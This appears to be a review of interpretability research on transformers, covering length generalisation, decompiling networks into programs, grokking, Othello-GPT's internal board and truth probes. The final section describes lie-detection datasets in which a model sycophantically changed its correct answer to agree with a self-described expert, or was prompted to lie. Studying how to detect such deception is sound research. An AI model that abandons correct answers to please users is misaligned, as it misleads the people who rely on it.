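The theorem gives no value for $N_0$. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program. Such an algorithm would make it possible to check whether any two C-RASP programs always agree, by running both on every string up to the computed length. But no method can check this for all programs, because C-RASP programs can encode equations in whole numbers.

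To encode $x \cdot y = z$, for example, a program accepts strings that begin with $n$ copies of the letter x and continue with $m$ blocks, each containing $n$ copies of z and one y. Helper letters let the program check the block lengths by counting. With $n = 3$ and $m = 2$, the string has three x's, two y's and six z's. Such pieces can be combined into a program that accepts at least one string if a given equation has a solution and accepts nothing otherwise. No algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has a solution, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem. Programs with two levels of counting are enough for the proof.

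This result concerns the worst case. Earlier work gives a computable bound for programs with one level of counting, which include the one for MAJORITY. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also find a bound for a fragment of C-RASP that can only compare counts with fixed numbers. The fragment can check whether an input has at least five 1s, but it can't compare the number of 1s with the number of 0s. It matches transformers that round to a fixed precision even inside attention.

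For this fragment, training strings of a length exponential in the program's size are always enough, and some programs need strings that long. For example, a program that accepts only the string of 1,000,000 a's can store that number in 20 binary digits, but that million-letter string is the only one that distinguishes it from a program that accepts nothing. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that such requirements help explain why length generalisation always fades eventually in practice. For tasks with programs as short as MAJORITY's, imperfect training seems a more likely cause.

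### Extracting programs from trained models

Even if a short program can solve a task, a network trained on that task may not run it. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) therefore extracts programs from trained networks.

The first step is to rewrite the network as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP whose instructions can contain the network's own learned weights. The program starts from two variables, the symbol at each position and the position's number. In the first layer, each vector is the sum of a symbol part and a position part, so an attention head's comparison splits into four: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each of these gets its own line in the program, and comparisons in later layers split in the same way. The translation is exact if the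 network's normalisation steps, which rescale each vector by an amount that depends on the vector, can be replaced with a fixed rescaling.

The resulting programs can be enormous. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a model with one layer of four heads became 56 lines, and a model with four such layers became 16,201,616. The method then prunes the program with causal tests, replacing inputs to an instruction with zeros or constants and keeping the replacement if the output barely changes. It translates and prunes in stages to avoid writing out the full program. Finally, it replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations, such as checking whether two symbols are equal, wherever the program still behaves like the model. The extraction counts as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 symbols, the program matches the model's prediction at every position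 that counted in training.

Both models for the most frequent character shrank to the same three lines, which tally the characters and output the commonest. For copying a string without repeated symbols, the extracted program amounts to this:

```
prev   = the symbol one position back
match  = the symbol at the earlier position whose prev equals the current symbol
output = match, or the end marker if nothing matches
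```

If the model is copying "a c d b" and has just written "c", the position of "d" has "c" as its `prev`, so the program outputs "d". This mechanism is an induction head, which theorists had proposed for this task and the method found automatically. `prev` is stable because it means the same thing at every position and for every symbol, and it is causally used because the output depends on it.

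Other extracted programs contain less abstraction. The program for counting looks up the next number in a table that maps 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on. Such a table can work for sequences of any length, but only if training covered every number in it. Length generalisation therefore doesn't show that a model has a general rule for adding one.

The models extended to longer inputs on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, and all eight yielded programs. They also extended on 14 of 17 formal languages, and nine of those 14 yielded programs. None of the six tasks on which models failed to extend yielded a program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues argue that the models that failed rely on tangled heuristics for which no short program exists. As evidence, they report that pruning these models usually had very limited success, even when they left the normalisation steps intact.

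Extraction can fail for other reasons, as it did for the five languages that extended to longer inputs but yielded no program. The model for brackets nested up to three deep stopped working when its normalisation steps were changed, while the models for depths of two, four and 12 kept working. A failed extraction is therefore only weak evidence that a particular model contains no short program.

### From small models to language models

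The decompiled models had at most a few layers, and each learned a single formal task. They used absolute position encodings, with a separate learned vector for each position. During training, the researchers shifted the inputs by random amounts so that the models learned the vectors for all positions up to 150. Otherwise, longer inputs would have used untrained vectors.

Most current language models encode positions differently. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that C-RASP with position operations can also express transformers that use two common alternative encodings, so they expect the same failures in those transformers. The proof does not extend the guarantee of success to them. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, because its training text is so varied.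 It might still contain short programs for particular tasks, such as the induction heads that researchers have found in language models.

### Written-out reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives a transformer the loop it lacks, because each new token can build on the ones before it. Zhou and colleagues labelled every symbol in a PARITY problem and had the model write down the label of each 1 with the running result, odd or even. Once the training strings had more than about 35 symbols, most models handled strings of 50 perfectly. However, when the task was to find the most frequent character, writing out steps reduced accuracy on longer strings, because the steps needed a more complicated program than the answer did.

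Earlier theorems showed that a transformer with a chain of thought can in principle carry out any computation. Kraus and colleagues prove that this is no longer true if the vocabulary is fixed and the steps must follow a C-RASP program, as the guarantee requires. The model can then solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits with gates that compare counts. Researchers believe that this class excludes some simple-looking tasks, such as tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements.

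Copying arbitrary strings and finding a variable's most recent value are both obstacles to extending to longer inputs. To avoid the first, Kraus and colleagues give each memory location a unique label, which they call a signpost. To avoid the second, they record changes instead of values. If a variable starts at 0 and the log reads "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1", there are two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the variable is now 1. The model can work this out by counting, without knowing which entry came last. With both methods and a supply of signposts that grows with the problem, the idealised learner can learn any computation in a form that extends to longer inputs.

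PARITY needs no signposts. For 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd". It stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. It can choose each word by comparing counts. In experiments with training strings of up to 30 symbols, this format worked on strings twice as long, while a more obvious format failed. On the five-object task, signposts alone let the model handle inputs 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved it further. These results come from the best three of seven runs.

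Kraus and colleagues also tried both devices on three open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Prompts whose worked examples used numbers as signposts generally improved accuracy on the five-object task and on evaluating logical formulas, with larger gains on longer problems. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without writing any steps. They did much better when a comment after each line gave the old and new values than when the code had no comments, though part of this gain may come from seeing each new value twice.

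## Reverse-engineered networks: modular addition, Othello and ordinary arithmetic

Before automatic decompiling, which is recent, researchers reverse-engineered trained networks by hand, studying weights and activations to work out how the parts produce the answer. They have come closest to a complete explanation for modular addition. For the board game Othello, they understand what a network represents better than how it computes those representations. For ordinary arithmetic in language models, they have found only parts of the mechanism.

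### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, as when 9 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, and training used about 30% of them. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

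The trained network represents each number $n$ as the angle $wn$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. With $k = 1$, each step from one number to the next is 360° ÷ 113, or about 3.19°. The angles for 50 and 80 are 159.29° and 254.87°, which add up to 414.16°. This is a full turn plus 54.16°, the angle for 17. A full turn is 113 steps, so dropping it subtracts 113 from the sum and gives the right answer, 130 − 113 = 17.

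The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with the addition identity from trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 50 and 80, the right-hand side is (−0.9354)(−0.2611) − (0.3536)(−0.9653) = 0.5855, the cosine of 54.16°. A matching identity gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score proportional to

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

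For a given $c$, the factors $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants, so the output weights can store them. The score peaks at $c = 17$, where the angle inside the cosine is a whole number of turns.

With $k = 1$ alone, 17 would score 1 and 18 would score 0.998, which are too close to tell apart reliably. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the total would be 5 for 17 and about −2 for 18.

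Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosine waves explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons in the multi-layer perceptron, 433 mostly follow a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%.

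This is one of the clearest learned abstractions found so far. Each answer has 113 pairs that lead to it, and the network computes nearly the same cosines and sines for all of them. Those values can be decoded, the output depends on them, and they keep the same form across pairs. But the network was tested only on new pairs of numbers it had already seen in training. Each number had appeared in about 34 training pairs in each position, and the network had learned a separate vector for it. If a number had never appeared in training, its vector would not have been placed on the circle.

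### The circuit forms before accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to track the circuit through training. At each stage they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies in its output, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on new pairs barely changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised solution disappeared and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training, probably drove both changes, because the circular solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. When they had enough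 training data, they generalised to new pairs without a delay.

An accuracy test at pass 9,000 would therefore have suggested that the network had only memorised its training examples, when it already contained most of the general solution. The memorised solution interfered with the network's answers until it faded.

### Why training finds this solution

A network can get every new pair right without using exactly this algorithm. As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts, later researchers named this one the "clock" and found networks that had learned an alternative, the "pizza". One network can contain several such algorithms in parallel.

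Two 2026 papers explain why circular features appear. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a two-layer network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequency with the largest starting strength and the best-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the rest until it dominates the neuron. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the phases of neurons that share a frequency spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel when the output layer sums the neurons' outputs.

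Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this analysis assumes from the outset that frequencies are the right way to describe the weights. They start from the training data instead. When the first number is 3, the correct answer is the second number shifted 3 places around the circle, and every other first number produces a shift in the same way. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under all such shifts and change only in phase. If the starting weights are small, each wave in a neuron grows almost independently of the others, and a neuron dies away unless it first passes a threshold set by weight decay.

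Wang and colleagues also gave 10% of their training pairs random answers. With the data and architecture fixed, whether a network learned the rule depended on weight decay. Without weight decay, a network learned all the training answers, including the random ones, and got none of the new pairs right. With weight decay of 0.0005, a network did not learn the random answers and generalised well. At 0.001, the network failed to learn.

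An inductive bias can also come from the architecture, though it evidently may not help if it favours the wrong kind of structure. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026), forcing all vectors in the residual stream to have length 1 removed the delay for both modular addition and modular multiplication. The vectors can then differ only in direction, which makes it natural for the network to represent a circle and leaves it less freedom to memorise. The same constraint failed on combining rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters and successful networks do not use circles. The constrained networks learned all their training pairs but did not generalise in any run.

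Networks that learn the same algorithm can still differ in how well they withstand damage and how quickly they learn a new task. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31. Ordinary training produced a circuit that used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, the circuit spread over 254. Both circuits used the circular algorithm, and their accuracies on new pairs were 99.8% and 97.6% respectively. The spread-out circuit withstood the deletion of random neurons better, but the smaller one learned subtraction about twice as fast, mainly by using neurons that had been idle.

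### Othello: a board inferred from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played, such as C5 and D6, but did not include the board or the rules.

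The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another model without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%. That model hadn't seen the missing games' move sequences in training, though some of those games pass through boards that other openings also reach.

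Li and colleagues looked for a board inside the model by training probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates of at least 20%, so the model seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

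The model's encoding of the board turned out to be linear, but earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, against 75% for linear probes of black and white. The legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to which player, so the model doesn't need to represent fixed colours. The direction that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next, so a single weighted sum can't reliably recover a disc's colour from it.

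### Editing the board

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model uses its board representation to choose moves. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit, adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer, and averaged 0.10 errors. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02.

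Half of Li and colleagues' tests used boards that no legal game can produce, so none can have occurred in training. On these boards, errors averaged 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. This is good evidence that the part of the model that picks moves works on any arrangement of discs. It is weaker evidence about the part that builds the board from the moves, because the edits bypass it.

Editing a model's internal board does not always change its moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023), probes on the last two layers decoded the board with 99.5% accuracy, but editing those layers had no effect on the predicted moves. By then the model has presumably finished the computation that depends on the board. Edits also had no effect on one-layer models, which chose legal moves about 95% of the time and whose boards could be decoded with about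 91% accuracy. A record of who placed each disc, without later captures, may be enough for that level of accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues did find attention heads that track one player's moves or the other's.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Trained on all the random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%, which is surprising if they track the board reliably.

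Yuan and Søgaard aligned the internal vectors of pairs of models, rather than probing for the board or editing it, and found similarities of 0.73 to 0.97 on random games. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems doubtful, because the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and 27% to 38% of their predicted moves on random games were still illegal. The models were therefore similar without having accurately learned which moves are legal.

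The rules of the game also affect how well edits to the model's internal board work. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same architecture on standard Othello and three simpler variants. In one variant, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own, and captures still happen but are rarer. In another, captured discs keep their colour, so every disc's colour follows from its square. The board was easy to decode in every model, but each simplification made edits less effective. Whether prediction requires the board does not seem to fully explain this difference, because legal moves in the first variant still depend on the whole board, yet edits along the probes' directions worked much less well there.

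Some evidence suggests that a model can use the same board representation under different rules. Brodjian and colleagues describe a single transformer trained on several Othello variants. *MetaOthello* (2026) formalises this set-up by letting both the test for legal moves and the effect of a move differ between games. The transformer largely shared one board representation across the variants, and probes trained on one variant could be used to edit the model's board representation in another.

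### Many narrow rules

Othello-GPT has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves at once. It can't update the board after every move, as a person following the game would, because a game has up to 60 moves, each update depends on the one before, and the model has only eight layers.

OthelloGPT seems to do so with many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 analysis that traced one such rule to a single neuron. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model's internal board towards "yours" for B4, C4 and D4. This is right if the move captured the discs on B4 and C4, but it can be wrong if the move was legal because of another line, and later layers then have to correct the board. The rule applies only to those squares, not to the same pattern one row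 down. The 2024 analysis concluded that the model's algorithm was probably a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules of thumb whose effects add up.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from up to four yes-or-no facts about the position, such as whether D1 is "yours". In one late layer, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal.

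To check that the neurons do what their trees describe, the researchers switched off those tied to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in the first group and 0.031 in the second. For the 48 squares outside the centre, it fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases, against 0.8% in the comparison group. The neurons therefore matter more for their own pattern than for others, but the model can usually still predict the move without them. Singh and colleagues infer that the model has other mechanisms, citing work on circuits that carry captures forward from move to move and do not fit this kind of rule.

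The model may also sometimes predict moves without using its board representation. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a rougher method is often enough. The board representation still matters in these positions, since edits to it continued to work late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average.

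If a world model consists of an internal state and an update rule that match the game's, the evidence that Othello-GPT uses a bag of heuristics counts mainly against the update rule. The evidence for the state is good, because the model's internal board is accurate and its predictions match that board even when the position is impossible. The evidence for the update rule is much weaker, because Othello has the same capture rule on every square and in every direction, while the model appears to have learned many local versions of it.

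For new games on the same board, it hardly matters whether a network has learned a general capture rule or many local ones, provided the local rules cover nearly all positions. On a larger board, a network with a general rule could apply it to the new squares once it had vectors for them, but rules about A4 and B4 would not help there. A network with a separate adder for each column of digits has the same weakness. Reliance on local rules also suggests looking for the remaining errors on the ordinary board in rare positions where several rules conflict.

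### Ordinary arithmetic in language models

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic from text, alongside everything else, so their circuits are harder to isolate. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that they too rely on a bag of heuristics. Its evidence includes neurons that respond to certain kinds of sum and promote certain answers. One neuron most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05", and the paper labels it as responding to results between 4 and 6 and to the digit pattern 005. The tokens it promotes next most strongly are "948" and "891", which have no obvious connection with 5. A neuron like this can't determine an answer alone, so the model has to combine many of them.

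Other work suggests something closer to the circular algorithm. Yildirim cites a 2024 finding that pretrained language models develop Fourier features for arithmetic, while models trained from scratch do not. These features are components that repeat at regular intervals along the number line. Ordinary numbers don't wrap around, so a circle alone can't represent them, but a helix could. If the helix makes one turn for every 10 numbers, the position around the turn gives the last digit and the height gives the approximate size.

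The two accounts predict different failures. If a model uses separate heuristics for different ranges, its accuracy should vary between ranges. It might do well on sums between 80 and 90 and badly on sums in a range that was rare in its training data. If it uses a helix, its errors should follow the same pattern everywhere. For example, if the height is slightly off, 47 + 38 might come out as 75 or 95, with the last digit still correct. Neither mechanism extends by itself to numbers that take up several tokens, because the model also needs a way to carry from one token to the next.

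The Fourier and heuristic accounts may also describe the same mechanism. A neuron that promotes every result ending in 5 repeats with a period of 10, so it is both a Fourier feature and a heuristic. If another neuron promotes results between 80 and 89, 85 is the only answer that both support. In the modular addition networks, He and colleagues found that single neurons are noisy and that only their sum reliably picks out the right answer, so someone who examined those neurons one at a time might well have described them as a bag of heuristics.

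An intervention could help distinguish these possibilities. If a language model has one shared code for the last digit, rotating that code by a tenth of a circle should raise the last digit by one for numbers of any size. If it has independent heuristics for each range, the same edit should work in some ranges and fail in others. This applies the carry test from two-digit addition to the last digit.

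### The limits of probing

Most of the evidence about Othello, and much of the evidence about language models, starts with a probe. A high score can mislead because the probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. The Othello board follows from the list of moves, so a powerful enough probe could compute it from any network that keeps a record of the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the first Othello study, whose probes were nonlinear. The objection is weaker against the later linear probes, because a weighted sum can't compute the board from the moves. The edits are stronger evidence against the objection.

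The comparison with random labels, known as a control task, identifies probes flexible enough to fit almost anything, but it does not show whether a property is easy to read from the input. In Othello, a square is empty if nobody has played on it, apart from the four central squares, which are filled at the start. A linear probe can therefore read which squares are empty from the list of moves, even if it learns random labels less well. Nanda and colleagues' probe for empty squares was 98.9% accurate straight after the first attention heads, before the model could have done much else.

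Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, deals with this by comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from all of it. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg tested this on transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a model has to infer how much their true effects differ, which the input does not include. Garg probed for the total weight the studies should get. The floor came from each study's reported sampling error, and the ceiling from those errors and the results.

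A probe's raw score can fall sharply on new data even when the model's representation has not broken down. When the test data changed so that sampling error mattered more, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The new data contained less information about the quantity, and the model kept about the same share of it as before. Its prediction errors were still 12 to 15 times as large, partly because the task was harder.

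A floor and a ceiling can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds, so interventions are still necessary, but their results can also be hard to interpret. Brodjian and colleagues also trained models to predict what an observer sees as two discs move around a flat world. Probes read the discs' positions well, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not move the discs in the predicted view. The researchers then trained a separate map from true positions to activations, and overwriting one layer's activations with the map's output did move the discs. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the researchers pushed in the wrong direction. The successful edit doesn't show that the model has an abstract code for the discs' positions, because the map apparently worked by writing in a rough picture of the next view.

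## Probing for truth across datasets

Truth is a demanding test of whether a direction represents a general concept, because statements on any subject can be true or false. If a language model has a single internal representation of truth, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on arithmetic, fiction and negated sentences. If the probe fails on these, it may have found a feature that correlates with truth only in statements about cities.

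### Training and scoring a truth probe

Researchers start with a list of statements, typically half true and half false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run each one through the model and record the residual stream at one layer, often at the final full stop, where attention has been able to gather information from the whole sentence. The simplest probe subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. Logistic regression instead finds the direction $w$ that best fits

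$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big)$$

where $h$ is a statement's activation vector, $\mu$ is the average over the training statements, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Either way, the result is called a truth direction, and a statement's score is its position along that direction.

The usual measure of success is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones, so flipping the sign of a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 would raise it to 0.9. AUROC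 depends only on the ranking, so a probe can do well even if its scores have a different midpoint on the new data.

### The claim of a single truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, concluded that sufficiently large language models compute whether a statement is true and represent the answer linearly. Part of their evidence was that probes trained on one dataset also worked on others. Garg compared some of their published accuracies with those of classifiers that saw only the statements' words and letter sequences, on tasks where chance accuracy is 50%.

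| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

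The top two rows are good evidence that the probes learned something general, since wording doesn't help at all. The bottom row shows how a probe can go wrong. A large first number tends to make "x is larger than y" true and "x is smaller than y" false, so a classifier that relies on this cue gets the new statements wrong. The probe on the 13B model did almost as badly and may have used the same cue. Training on both comparisons makes the cue useless.

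In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why training might produce a truth direction. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model can better predict what comes next if it can detect whether the preceding statements were true. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, but learned to separate true from false linearly only much later. This account explains why a truth signal would be useful, but it gives less reason to expect a single signal for kinds of statement that rarely appear together.

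### Negation and harder statements

Whether a truth probe transfers can depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes for city locations were nearly perfect from layer 4, but from layer 4 to layer 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0. A probe that detects only whether the city and the country match would give this result, because it would score the false statement "Paris is not in France" above the true statement "Paris is not in Australia".

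By the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues separated a direction that reverses under negation from one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. Earlier researchers had looked only at layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space, but that result now seems to describe an intermediate stage of the model's computation.

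In a later layer, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on plain, negated and combined statements about cities. The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt included a question about whether the statement was correct. This transfer is impressive because the sums and the statements about cities have little wording in common.

Probes transferred much worse to statements that take more steps to check. In one task, each statement listed five cities and made a claim such as that exactly two of them are in Germany. A probe trained on this task scored 0.82 on it, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. This may be because the model can check two cities by comparing them, without counting. Probes trained on two-step sums also scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer these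 questions itself, and harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the poor transfer.

### Rewriting statements without changing their meaning

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained the probe on each new version of the data to test whether the model still separated true from false at all, rather than whether an old probe transferred. They used four datasets and ten models from four families. They added typos or stray punctuation to the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, put them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"), or negated them, which reverses the truth value.

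To measure how unfamiliar a statement was, they used its perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $u_i$ is the $i$-th of the statement's $N$ tokens, and $P$ is the probability the model gave it. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity closely tracked how rare the statement's word sequences were in that text.

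On the simplest dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the rewrites, and it fell as the rewrites raised perplexity. AUROC generally declined on the other datasets and models too, though the strength of the decline varied a lot. The standardised slope of AUROC against perplexity was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the least robust model, and only −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

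This is stronger evidence against a robust truth representation than a failed transfer would be, because a retrained probe can find the truth direction even if it has moved. But typos can also destroy information. If noise garbles the name of a city, nobody can be sure whether the statement is true, and AUROC should fall. Translation avoids this problem, yet it lowered AUROC markedly while barely changing perplexity. That result is more worrying for the model, though translation errors or weaker knowledge in French and Spanish could contribute. It also shows that perplexity doesn't capture everything that makes an input difficult.

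Negation had almost no effect on the retrained nonlinear probes. Haller and colleagues infer that when an older probe fails on negated statements, the cause is the probe, not the model's representation. This fits the finding that the stable direction exists but a probe can fail to find it.

### Angles between truth directions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes on seven question-answering datasets that ranged from trivia to biology and mathematics. The labels recorded whether the model's own answer was right, which is related to, but different from, whether a given statement is true. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. The cosine similarity between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5, compared with over 0.7 for the two most similar datasets.

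Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh also gave much worse results than training on the seventh. Even the best weighted sum of the six directions did not match training on the seventh. These results cast serious doubt on the idea that a sufficiently varied training set will reveal a universal truth direction.

The angles themselves are weaker evidence. A cosine just below 0.5 means an angle just over 60°, which is hardly orthogonal, and an ordinary cosine gives equal weight to dimensions in which the activations barely vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, instead use

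$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the data have variance 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and two probes have directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. The weighted cosine is 0.998, because they disagree only along an axis that hardly matters.

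Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The 98% is less remarkable than it looks because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained for those data and ranks them well, any probe with closely matching scores must also do well. Still, the comparison shows that nearly orthogonal directions aren't enough to establish separate concepts of truth. The failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues measured don't depend on angles, so they still need an explanation.

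### General and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are partly right, because a model can have some directions that separate true statements from false ones in many domains and others that do so in only one. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes scored above 0.95 in the domain they were trained on and transferred well among all five.

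Two kinds of lying were exceptions, and probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on them. In the sycophancy data, the model had changed its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the inverted data, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected a false statement and a true one counted as a lie.

In the other direction, a probe trained on inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It makes sense that its output was reversed, because its training labels had put false statements on the honest side. A probe that detected only literal truth would have scored close to 0, while one that detected only whether a statement fits the request would have scored close to 1 on most of the ordinary data, where the prompt asked for a fact. This probe seems to have detected a mixture of the two.

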